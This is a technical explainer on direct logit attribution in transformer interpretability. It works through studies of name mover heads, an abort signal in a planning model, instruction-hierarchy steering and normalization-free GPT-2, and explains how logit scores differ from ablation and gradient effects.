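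The full set of scores is easier to read when the vocabulary is small. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 tokens for placing a digit, one for each digit in each cell. They projected the outputs of middle-layer heads onto these tokens across 6,400 puzzles. Many of the heads attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three boxes. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of absent digits. This rule would have been hard to spot with a single target token, because each head would have had only one positive or negative score. Later layers also use these heads' outputs, so the direct scores measure only part of what the heads do.

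DLA scores a token, which may be only part of a word. Rana studied prompts that ask for a one-word answer and forbid the most natural one. Of the 2,500 forbidden words, 1,071 are a single token in their preferred spelling. For the others, Rana scored the first token, which may also begin other words.

The main comparison there is between 438 prompts on which the model used the forbidden word despite the ban and 465 on which it did not. Without the ban, the model would have given that word a probability of at least 0.8 on every prompt. In the last layer, the MLP added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word in the failures and 9.7 in the successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. The two groups had nearly identical scores without the ban.

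The totals had to differ somewhat because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the word appeared. The new information is how the difference splits between attention and the MLP, and most of it is in the MLP scores. Rana also replaced the attention output of single layers with its value from the run without the ban. This changed the word's probability by at most 0.10, which is consistent with the small attention scores. Rana didn't run this test on the MLP outputs, so attribution is the only evidence for the larger difference there.

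### Name movers in GPT-2 small

The best-known use of these scores is on the indirect-object task, whose prompts mention two names and then repeat one, as in the earlier example where John gives a drink to Mary. The correct continuation is the name that appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that produce this answer. On more than 99% of the paper's prompts, the model gave "Mary" (the indirect object) a higher logit than "John" (the subject). The average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

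For DLA, the natural choice is to project each component's output at the last token onto the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John". Most of the 144 heads score close to zero. Three heads in late layers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (counting layers and heads from zero), have large positive scores. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads because they attend from the last position to a name and copy it to the output. The more strongly such a head attends to a name, the further its output points along that name's unembedding vector (correlation above 0.81).

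Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, have large negative scores. These negative name mover heads also attend to the names, but their outputs lower the logit of the name they attend to.

A high score could in principle be a coincidence of these prompts, so Wang and colleagues also used the weights to test whether the heads copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the name movers copy names in general, and their scores on the prompts reflect that.

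The full explanation involves 26 heads, most of which get very small DLA scores. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". These heads don't need to write "Mary" into the residual stream. DLA finds the last step of the mechanism, and a researcher has to look for the earlier steps with other methods. DLA also doesn't show that other heads take over part of the job when someone ablates the name movers.

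### An abort signal in a planning model

The scores are easier to check in a one-layer model than in GPT-2 small, where a component can act indirectly through many layers. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained one-layer models to find paths through a fixed directed graph. The prompt contains a start node and a target node but not the graph, so the model has to learn the graph from the training paths. It generates each path one node at a time. Half of the training sequences end with a step between two unconnected nodes, followed by an abort token. In these sequences, the model is trained only to predict the abort token, so it learns to flag invalid steps without learning to make them.

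Feng and colleagues used six models for the attribution, each with two heads and a stream of width 384, and each trained on its own graph of 300 nodes. The final stream is the sum of the stream before the MLP (embeddings plus attention) and the MLP output. The final LayerNorm has no bias, so the abort logit is exactly the sum of their scores.

They then compared prompts that differ in a single node. In the first version, the path ends with an invalid step. In the second, they replaced the node before the last one so that the steps into and out of it both exist in the graph. The target is reachable from the last node in both versions, so an unreachable target can't be what causes the model to abort.

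| End of the path | Abort logit | Score before the MLP | Score of the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | 29.0 | −0.68 | +29.6 |
| Same last node, previous node replaced, valid step | 0.3 | −1.15 | +1.5 |
| Ordinary valid path | 3.0 | −0.95 | +4.0 |

Making the last step valid lowers the abort logit by 28.7 and the MLP's score by 28.1. Splitting the MLP's score by neuron shows that a few neurons contribute most of it. Of the 1,536 neurons, 16 contribute more than 0.25 logits each on invalid steps, and the ten largest contribute between 63% and 87% of the MLP's score.

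Even on valid paths, where the model has no reason to abort, the MLP adds 4.0 to the abort logit. But it raises the best next node's logit by more, so its score for the abort logit minus that node's logit is −8.1. After an invalid step, the same score is +22.4.

There is good reason to trust the MLP's score in this model. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the MLP, so no later layer can respond to its output. Ablation also supports the score. When Feng and colleagues set the MLP output to zero and recomputed the final normalization, the probability of the abort token fell from 0.987 to 0.000.

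The score before the MLP stays near −1 whether or not the step is valid, but attention still affects the decision. When the researchers stopped both heads from attending to the previous node, the abort probability fell from 0.987 to 0.008. Attention brings in information about the previous node, and the MLP depends on that information to raise the abort logit. DLA misses this indirect effect because it measures only what a component writes directly towards the token.

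The MLP has a large score, but part of the comparison that determines whether the step is valid probably happens before the MLP. The head that attends more to the previous node gives that node 58% of its attention after an invalid step and 17% after a valid one, so its attention already depends on how the two nodes are related. DLA locates where the answer enters the abort logit, which can be later than where the model works it out.

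### Scores for single source tokens

A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from, so its score splits in the same way. With RMSNorm, the part that comes from position $j$ is

$$\mathrm{DLA}_{l,h,j}(t) = \frac{A_{ij}}{s}\; u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot W_O^{l,h} v_j\right)$$

With LayerNorm, the vector $W_O^{l,h} v_j$ must be centred first. Adding these terms over all positions gives the head's score, apart from any bias the model adds separately.

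*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* uses such terms to find the input words behind a prediction. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. The paper's method, ALTI-Logit, attributes this difference largely to "report", the singular noun the verb must agree with. The paper also tried erasing each word in turn, taking the length of the gradient, and multiplying the gradient by the input. These three methods gave different results, and none pointed to "report".

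ALTI-Logit is the version described earlier that divides each state's contribution among the input words. If $m_{j,w}^{l-1}$ is the estimated share of word $w$ in the state at position $j$ before layer $l$, the word's score is

$$\sum_l \sum_j m_{j,w}^{l-1} \sum_h \mathrm{DLA}_{l,h,j}(t)$$

The paper illustrates this with the prediction "time". Suppose two states contribute 10 and 4 logits to it, and "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second. The score of "upon" is then $10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$. If the first state is at the position of "upon", the simpler version, which ignores this mixing, would give that word all 10 of the state's logits.

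The paper evaluated the two methods by checking how highly they rank the words that grammatically determine the correct form, such as the subject of a verb. Both ranked these words highly more consistently than the gradient and erasure methods did. ALTI-Logit did better than the simpler version when the relevant word was far from the prediction. This agreement with grammar makes the explanations plausible, but a model could use other cues and still choose the right form.

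The source-token scores also leave out the MLP layers, which don't read from other positions and so have no source token. How much this omits depends on the model. In the planning model, the MLP supplies all of the abort logit after an invalid step, so source-token scores would miss it entirely.

### Scores for parts of a prompt

Adding the terms for a stretch of text gives a score for a whole instruction. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used this on prompts where a system message and a user message conflict, for example because one asks for English and the other for French. The model should follow the system message. For each head, they added up the terms over the tokens of the system's instruction, $\mathcal{A}$, and over those of the user's, $\mathcal{B}$:

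$$\phi_{\mathcal{A}}^{l,h} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{DLA}_{l,h,j}(t), \qquad \phi_{\mathcal{B}}^{l,h} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}} \mathrm{DLA}_{l,h,j}(t)$$

The token $t$ is the one the model is about to output. If the user's instruction contributes more to $t$ than the system's does by some margin, the method edits the head by multiplying the stored value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. The model then generates its answer.

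On the simplest set of conflicting prompts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 6.8% of the time without the edit. To test whether DLA was a good way of choosing heads, Zeng and colleagues tried several alternatives:

| Heads edited | System message followed | Repetitive, degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by DLA | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
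| Those that DLA did not choose | 5.4% | 0.38% |
| Chosen by gradient times activation | 83.8% | 0.02% |

Editing the heads that DLA did not select had no useful effect, so the scores do carry information about which heads matter here. The comparison with a random half is harder to judge because several heads in Llama-3.1-8B share each set of value vectors, and the method edits a shared set if any one of its heads qualifies. The DLA selection can therefore cover well over half of the model, and the remainder can be small. Since editing everything works equally well, the main benefit of choosing heads is fewer degenerate outputs.

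Zeng and colleagues leave the final normalization out of their formula. The missing divisor doesn't affect which instruction contributes more to a head's score, because it would shrink both sums equally, but it does affect the margin. Omitting the gain is more serious, because the gain weights coordinates differently and can change which sum is larger. The selection evidently worked well enough for steering, but the numbers behind it are not true contributions to the logit.

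### Ablations under the name of DLA

Some papers use "direct logit attribution" for a different method. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) uses it to mean patching out one component at a time and measuring how much the logit changes. In the terms used here, this is an ablation. It measures each component's total effect, so the individual results need not sum to the logit.

Van Breda and Acar studied NeSymReS, a transformer that reads a set of data points and outputs an equation that fits them. They ranked its components by the change in the logit, patched out all of them, and then restored them in order of rank. Restoring the first 50 did not improve the output, and the model needed nearly all of its components to work properly. From this they concluded that direct logit attribution mostly captures correlations and is of limited use for finding the components that cause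 a behaviour.

However, they tested a ranking by single ablations. The DLA formula could not have been applied to the components they studied, because those belong to the model's encoder, the half that processes the input data. The encoder has its own stream, which never reaches the unembedding and affects the logits only through the decoder's attention heads. Their result is a reason to be careful about building an explanation from components ranked one at a time, but it provides little evidence about DLA in the usual sense.

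Descriptions of the usual method can also blur the distinction. Feng and colleagues describe the MLP's score as the amount of abort logit that would disappear if the MLP's contribution were zero. This is correct only if the divisor stays at its recorded value, and they note that the score does not come from rerunning the model. When a paper reports "direct logit attribution", the number of forward passes helps show which method it used. Scores that come from one pass and sum to the logit are DLA, while a method that needs a new pass for every component is an ablation.

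## Choosing what to score: logit differences, opposing contributions and probabilities

DLA splits a token's logit exactly, but a logit has no natural zero point. Adding the same constant $k$ to every logit leaves every probability as it was:

$$\frac{e^{z_t + k}}{\sum_s e^{z_s + k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{z_t}}{e^k \sum_s e^{z_s}} = P(t)$$

The level of a model's logits is therefore arbitrary. The single-author preprint *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports typical logits of −77.8 in GPT-2 small and 23.6 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for tokens predicted with a probability of at least 0.3. A component that lowered every logit in GPT-2 by 10 would score −10 for the correct answer but have no effect on the prediction.

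### Comparing with another token

A logit difference removes the ambiguity, because the constant cancels. It also has a direct meaning, since $z_a - z_b = \log\left(P(a)/P(b)\right)$. Centring the unembedding, as TransformerLens can do, removes the constant too. It scores a token against the average of all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, which is the same as averaging its logit differences with each of them:

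$$z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_s z_s = \frac{1}{V}\sum_s (z_t - z_s)$$

These scores can rank the same components very differently. Suppose a model's vocabulary consists of "Mary", "John" and "the", and four components add the following amounts to the three logits:

| Component | Mary, John, the | Raw score for Mary | Mary − John | Mary − the | Mary − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, +5, +5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
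| B | +4, +4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
| C | +2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| D | 0, −2, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

The raw score ranks A first, although A changes no probability. B raises the logits of both names, so it helps explain why the model predicts a name but not why it predicts Mary rather than the other name. D has a raw score of zero but affects the choice between the names as much as C does.

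The choice of comparison token therefore partly determines what a logit difference measures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same issue with comparison prompts. Swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that only establish that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both prompts.

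Without an obvious alternative answer, one option is to compare the token with its strongest competitor. Oskin does this in removal experiments, where the raw logit is particularly unreliable. In GPT-2, the raw logit and the gap to the strongest competitor disagreed about the direction of an effect in up to 45% of cases. Another option is to weight the competitors by their probabilities. For small changes,

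$$\Delta \log P(t) \approx \Delta z_t - \sum_s P(s)\, \Delta z_s$$

Unlike the plain average, this ignores changes to the thousands of tokens that the model was never going to choose.

### The same logit change, different probabilities

Probability is what a user of the model sees, which makes it a tempting thing to score directly. But the effect of a logit contribution on a probability depends on where the logits already are. Take three tokens X, Y and Z, and a component that adds 2 to the logit of X:

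| Logits of X, Y, Z before | P(X) before | P(X) after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 0, 0 | 0.12% | 0.91% | 0.8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% | 78.7% | 45.4 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.4 |

In every row, the component multiplies the odds of X against Y by the same factor, $e^2 \approx 7.4$, but the probability changes by 45 points in one row and by less than one point in the others.

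Changes in probability also don't split into a sum of fixed contributions from each component. If three tokens, including X, start with equal logits and two components each add 2 to X's logit, the first raises P(X) by 45.4 percentage points and the second by 17.8. Adding them in the opposite order swaps these figures, even though both components do the same thing.

A component can also raise P(X) without changing the logit of X. Subtracting 2 from both Y and Z raises P(X) from 33.3% to 78.7%, just as adding 2 to X did, because the resulting logits differ only by a constant. Subtracting 2 from Y alone raises it to 46.8%. The component's raw score for X is zero in both cases. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) accounts for this on multiple-choice questions by measuring the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the mean change over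 all four options.

Low probabilities also have little room to fall. If P(X) is 0.91%, adding 2 to the logit of X raises it by 5.4 percentage points, while subtracting 2 lowers it by only 0.8. Components that lower the logit of an unlikely token are therefore hard to detect when the score is a probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found an example in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name, then restored one head's output at a time from the original run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They detected both negative name movers when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used probability.

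This is a difference of one head, and when they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, both metrics detected both heads. The argument from the shape of the softmax is stronger than this evidence. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the answer.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both logits and probabilities, because logits have different scales in different models and can rise for the whole vocabulary at once. A probability corrects for these general shifts and shows whether the token is competitive with other tokens.

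Some methods compute scores in logits but test them with probabilities. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, trace a single token's unembedding vector back through the model to score its inputs. They test the scores by blanking out the highest-scoring input words and measuring the fall in the correct token's probability. This is a reasonable test of whether the words matter, but it can't confirm the size of a logit contribution, because a large contribution may barely change a probability near 0 or 1.

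### Soft-capped logits

Some models apply one more function between the unembedding and the softmax. Google's Gemma 2 limits each final logit to a range of −30 to 30 by computing

$$z'_t = c \tanh\left(\frac{z_t}{c}\right), \qquad c = 30$$

Gemma 3 no longer has this soft cap, but Gemma 3n does. The `final_logit_softcapping` setting in a model's configuration file shows whether the cap applies.

With a soft cap, adding a constant to every logit changes the probabilities. For a cap of $c = 30$, logits of 10 and 0 become 9.6 and 0, a difference of 9.6. Adding 20 to both gives 30 and 20, which become 22.8 and 17.5, a difference of 5.4. DLA still splits the uncapped logits exactly, but the difference between two of them is no longer the log odds between the tokens, and a component that raises every logit equally can affect the prediction. To approximate the effect of a small change on the capped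 difference, one can multiply each token's contributions by the slope of the cap at its uncapped logit $z_t$, $1 - \tanh^2(z_t/c)$, before taking the difference. The slope is 1 at a logit of zero and 0.42 at 30.

### How many components make a prediction?

After choosing a score, researchers often report how much of the total a few components account for. Oskin shows that this share depends heavily on which total they use.

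The study's main model, the baseline, has the GPT-2 small architecture without bias terms. Oskin trained it and five variants with different MLP units on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The other twelve are published models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral. The study does not include models with parallel blocks, such as Pythia.

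A component here is a single neuron or one of the 64 channels in an attention head's averaged value vector. The baseline has 46,080 of them. Each component's score is ordinary DLA with a centred unembedding, and the net $N$ is the sum of these scores, excluding the embeddings' direct contribution. Oskin ranked the components by score and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of each of three totals: the net $N$, the sum of the positive scores, and the sum of the absolute values of all scores.

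The number of components needed to reach 90% of the total depends on how the total is calculated. Suppose two components score +5 and +4, twenty score +1 each, and nineteen score −1 each. The net is 10, so the two largest components reach 90% of it. The positive scores add up to 29, and reaching 90% of that takes 20 components. The absolute values add up to 48, and reaching 90% of that takes 37.

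On the baseline, the median counts over 115 predictions were:

- **53** against the net
- **11,974** against the positive scores
- **23,971** against the absolute values

Every one of these predictions was the model's own first choice, with a probability of at least 0.3. The published models show the same gap:

| Model | Components for 90% of the net | For 90% of the absolute total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
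| OPT, 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 752 |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |

The 90% threshold makes little difference. In the models where Oskin varied it, using 80% or 99% changed the count against the net by at most about a quarter. Counting each attention head as one component matters more, lowering the baseline's count from 53 to 24. Confident predictions need fewer components than uncertain ones.

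The counts differ so much because most of the contributions cancel. The negative scores add up to a median of seven times the net across the eighteen models, and twenty times the net on the baseline. (The abstract loosely calls this seven times the mass "carrying" the token. It can't be larger than the sum of the positive scores, or the net would be negative.)

This also affects what "53 components carry 90% of the prediction" means. If the negative scores add up to 20 times the net, the positive ones must add up to 21 times the net. The 53 components supply 0.9 of that 21, or about 4% of everything pushing the token up. Leaving out the other positive scores barely changes the total, but only because the omitted negative scores nearly cancel them.

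The count also depends on the comparison token. Oskin compared pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, so the token that wins at one position is a plausible loser at the other. In the six models tested, the loser's net push was 63 to 84% of the winner's. Much of the push counted in the winner's centred score therefore also goes to its rival, and would cancel in a logit difference. The 53 components explain why the token scores far above an average token, but a different set may explain why it beat the runner-up.

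### Do the opposing contributions matter?

Oskin concludes that the cancelling contributions are mostly overhead, a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organized, but cancellation alone doesn't establish this. In the small example, removing all nineteen components that contribute −1 each, while holding the scale fixed, would raise the logit from 10 to 29. A small net means that the positive and negative contributions nearly balance, but changing either side can still affect the output.

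Oskin therefore tested whether the negative contributions depend on the token being scored. If the model had a specific mechanism for rejecting a plausible answer, the losing tokens in the paired positions should receive more opposition than other tokens. Oskin compared the losing token's scores with those of a competitor from the model's top fifty, those of a random token, and the losing token's own scores with their signs shuffled.

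The losing token did not stand out from the competitor or the random token. In the baseline model, its negative scores totaled 0.96 times the size of its positive ones, compared with 0.97 for the competitor and 1.02 for the random token. It took 26% of all components to account for 90% of its negative total, the same share as with shuffled signs. When Oskin removed the eight components that pushed its logit down most, the logit rose by 0.3, compared with 0.0 in the same test on the competitor. In the other five models, the increases for these two tokens also differed by no more than one logit. The losing token's scores usually still had a positive sum, and it lost because the winner's sum was larger.

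A separate experiment supports the overhead idea. Oskin fitted a fixed linear map that predicts each layer's update from the residual stream it receives, and reports that the map explains 74% of the update on the baseline. This figure is the square root of a ratio of squared lengths, so the map accounts for roughly 55% of the squared length. When Oskin replaced a single layer with its map at the position of the prediction, the model still produced the same token in a median of 92% of cases. This suggests that much of what a layer writes isn't specific to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the negative scores come from that part.

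These tests are good evidence against a large, general "not this token" signal but weaker evidence against suppression by particular heads. Some heads are known to suppress tokens, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and Zhang and Nanda's patching shows that these affect the output. Oskin also cites work by McDougall and colleagues on heads that suppress a token the model is about to copy.

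Both findings can be true. A head that suppresses copying acts when the model is about to repeat a token from earlier in the text, and Oskin did not select the pairs for that situation. The choice of unit may also hide such heads, because a head's output is spread over 64 channels and removing the eight most negative components can leave most of a suppressing head in place. Medians over a hundred pairs would also not show an effect that is strong in only a few of them.

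The signed total is also a poor denominator when it is close to zero. If two components score +5 and −4.9, the first accounts for 5,000% of the net. In one of Oskin's training runs, four attention channels wrote large constants at every position and dominated the sum, so one or two components seemed to account for 90% of the net. After Oskin removed each component's constant part, it took 94 components to reach 90%.

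The problem gets worse when a method repeatedly divides by a signed total. Oskin reports that Chen and colleagues found that dividing this way through several layers made their ranking of components no better than chance. They fixed this by keeping the divisor from falling below a fraction of the absolute total. For a single prediction, reporting the positive and negative sums next to the net is enough to show whether a percentage of the net is meaningful.

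## The final normalization: why a contribution is not the effect of removal

DLA scores add up because they all use the frozen scale, the divisor from the actual run. Removing a component would change that divisor, which would change how much every other component adds to the logits.

### Three definitions of a direct contribution

In the earlier example with two heads, the embedding and head A each write (3, 0) and head B writes (0, 8). The logit difference is the first coordinate of the normalized stream, 0.849. A component's direct contribution to it could mean any of these:

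1. The first coordinate of the component's output, divided by the frozen scale of 7.071. This is DLA.
2. The fall in the logit difference after subtracting the output from the final stream and recomputing the scale. This is the direct effect of removal.
3. The dot product of the output with the gradient of the logit difference at the final stream. This is the rate at which the difference would change if the output grew.

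| Component | Frozen scale | Removal, scale recomputed | Gradient times output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.424 | 0.352 | 0.272 |
| Head A | 0.424 | 0.352 | 0.272 |
| Head B | 0 | −0.566 | −0.543 |
| Sum before rounding | 0.849 | 0.138 | 0 |

Removing the embedding leaves a stream of (3, 8), whose RMS is $\sqrt{(9+64)/2} \approx 6.042$. The logit difference falls by 0.352 to 3 / 6.042 ≈ 0.497. Removing head B leaves (6, 0), whose RMS is 4.243, and the difference rises to 1.414. Head B has a DLA score of zero, yet its presence lowers the odds in favour of the first token from 4.1:1 to 2.3:1.

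The removal effects don't add up to the logit difference, and each depends on what else has been removed. Once head B is removed, removing head A has no effect, because (6, 0) and (3, 0) both normalize to (1.414, 0).

The disagreement between DLA and removal has a simple formula. Let $f$ be the logit or logit difference without its constant bias terms, $s$ the recorded scale, and $s'$ the scale after removing the output $c$. Removal takes away the component's own contribution and multiplies the rest, $f - \mathrm{DLA}_c$, by $s/s'$. The fall in $f$ is therefore

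$$f(x) - f(x - c) = \mathrm{DLA}_c + \left(1 - \frac{s}{s'}\right)\left(f - \mathrm{DLA}_c\right)$$

For head B, $s/s'$ is 1.667 and the others contribute 0.849, which gives 0 − 0.667 × 0.849 = −0.566. The second term is the whole gap between the head's contribution and the effect of removing it. This term can be large because the scale changes a lot or because the other components contribute a lot, even when the component itself is small. The same rescaling is one source of self-repair in ablation experiments, since a smaller divisor scales up every remaining component.

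### Why the gradient scores sum to zero

RMSNorm ignores the length of its input, so multiplying the final stream by any positive number $\lambda$ leaves the logits unchanged:

$$f(\lambda x) = f(x)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\lambda$ must be zero. At $\lambda = 1$, the chain rule gives

$$x \cdot \nabla f(x) = 0$$

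The stream $x$ is the sum of all component outputs, so this dot product is the sum of all the gradient scores. Making every output 1% longer would not change the normalized stream, so the individual effects must cancel. The small constant that implementations add to the divisor makes the cancellation very slightly inexact. LayerNorm behaves the same way, apart from its constant bias, because lengthening a vector before centring it only lengthens the centred vector.

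Writing out the gradient shows how these scores relate to DLA:

$$c \cdot \nabla f(x) = \mathrm{DLA}_c - f \, \frac{c \cdot x}{x \cdot x}$$

The fraction is the component's projection share, meaning how much of the stream's length it supplies. With LayerNorm, $c$ and $x$ must be centred first. The gradient therefore subtracts $f$ times this share from each component's DLA score to account for the component's part in the divisor. In the example, head B's share is 64 / 100, so its score is 0 − 0.849 × 0.64 = −0.543. The embedding's share is 18%, which lowers its score from 0.424 to 0.272. Since the shares add up to one, the subtracted amounts add up to $f$ and exactly cancel the sum of the DLA scores.

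These scores are useful for predicting the effects of small changes. If head B's output were 1% longer, the logit difference would fall by about 0.0054, a hundredth of head B's score. But the scores can't explain why the logit difference is 0.849, because they always sum to zero.

If the code detaches the scale, treating it as a constant during the backward pass, $f$ becomes a linear function of the stream, and the gradient times the output equals DLA. A tool described as computing gradient-based direct effects may therefore be computing either the first or the third column of the table.

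TransformerLens holds the normalization scale fixed. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a tool for inspecting small language models, defines direct effects through gradients. To measure a component's direct effect on the model's output, it multiplies the vector the component wrote by the gradient just before the final normalization. The function that does this doesn't detach the scale. It uses the gradient from an earlier backward pass, and an ordinary backward pass differentiates through the normalization. For attributions between two parts inside the model, a separate setting, off by default, detaches the scale before the receiving part.

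A user can check any such tool by choosing a logit difference as the target and adding up the scores of all components, including the embeddings and biases. If the total equals the logit difference minus its constant terms, the tool froze the scale. If the total is close to zero, the tool took the gradient through the normalization.

### GPT-2 without normalization

The gap between DLA and removal would disappear if the divisor were the same on every input. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, produced versions of GPT-2 for which this is true. They replaced each LayerNorm with a block that still subtracts the mean and applies the gain and bias, but divides by a fixed number:

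$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar{\sigma}} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average standard deviation over many tokens at the moment of replacement. The resulting block is linear apart from a constant.

Replacing all the normalization blocks at once broke the model beyond repair, so they replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText. They also split the normalization before each attention layer in two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, which gives GPT-2 small 37 normalization blocks. They replaced the first MLP block at step 20 and another every two steps until they had replaced all twelve. They then replaced the query–key blocks, the value blocks and, at step 104, the final normalization. Training continued to step 300. The procedure used about 157 million tokens and took 1.5 GPU hours. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters,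 it took 26 GPU hours.

An extra term in the training loss penalized differences between positions in the standard deviation of the final stream. Without it, an early version of the procedure worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models. The term helps because a fixed divisor suits every token only if the streams at all positions have similar lengths. Training remained delicate, and some runs failed when gradients exploded.

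Fine-tuning can change a model's loss for reasons unrelated to normalization, so Baroni and colleagues also trained a control model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms in place. These are the cross-entropy losses on a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization | Cost against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
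| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

Removing normalization reduces performance slightly, and longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the drop. Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling at inference time. That seems right for GPT-2 on average.

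The normalization-free GPT-2 XL can do much worse than the original on unusual inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, its mean loss is 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. This is because of three text samples out of 10,000, which contain tokens or combinations of tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs and other control characters. The loss on single tokens is as high as 5 million. The median losses of the two models are close, at 1.09 and 1.01. A normal GPT-2 can't fail in quite this way, because normalization fixes the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding (before the gain and bias) and so limits the size of the logits.

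The models also differ internally. In ordinary GPT-2 medium, the length of the residual-stream vector at the first token grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without normalization, it stays between about 300 and 500, and the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls from 55.3% to 45.3%. So a DLA score from a normalization-free model is exact for that model but only suggestive about the original. Baroni and colleagues also advise caution when using one model as a stand-in for the other.

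Researchers have also designed transformers to work without normalization from the start. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* replaces it with the function Derf, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, with parameters $\alpha$ and $s$, applied to each coordinate separately, and reports better performance than LayerNorm and RMSNorm across a range of tasks. With Derf before the unembedding, a component like head B, which writes only to the second coordinate, could no longer affect the first. But Derf flattens out for large inputs, so the effect of removing a component would still depend on what the others had written to the same coordinates.

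### How large is the gap in a real model?

Baroni and colleagues used their models to measure how far DLA is from the direct effect of removal. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they computed both quantities for the logit of the correct next token, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They then divided the average absolute gap by the average absolute effect of removal:

| GPT-2 small | Gap as a share of the removal effect | 95% interval |
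|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Without normalization | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since removing a head can't change a fixed divisor, and it confirms that the code works. The difference between the original and the control could easily be noise, given how wide the intervals are.

The 49% is a ratio of two averages, so heads with large effects dominate it, and it does not mean that each head's score is off by half. If one head had an effect of 1 and a gap of 0.5, while nine others each had an effect of 0.01 and no gap, the ratio would be 46%. Baroni and colleagues chose this measure because they found that the gap was not a consistent proportion of the effect across samples.

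The gap also depends on whether the target is a single logit or a logit difference. The correct token's logit includes a level that all the logits share, and a change of scale moves that level without affecting the probabilities. Suppose a head's output is a tenth as long as the final stream, is at right angles to everything else in it, and has a DLA score of zero. Removing it increases $s/s'$ from 1 to 1.005. If the correct token's logit is −77.8, the typical value that Oskin gives for GPT-2 small, and all of it scales with the stream, the logit falls by 0.39. The other tokens' logits fall by nearly as much. The same change of scale raises a logit difference of 3.56, the average for the indirect-object prompts, by only 0.018.

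So part of the 49% may be a shift that is the same for all tokens and doesn't affect the softmax. Centring the unembedding before the measurement would take out much of this shift. Even so, the percentage might not be lower for logit differences, because a shared shift enters both the gap and the removal effect in the denominator. Baroni and colleagues report the figure only for the correct token's logit. It shows that DLA and removal can differ substantially in GPT-2 small, but it is not an error bar for scores on logit differences.

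An earlier comparison in the same model is more reassuring. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. They found that the last four MLP layers contribute most to raising the later years' scores. They multiplied a component's output by the unembedding, without dividing by any scale, to see which years it promotes.

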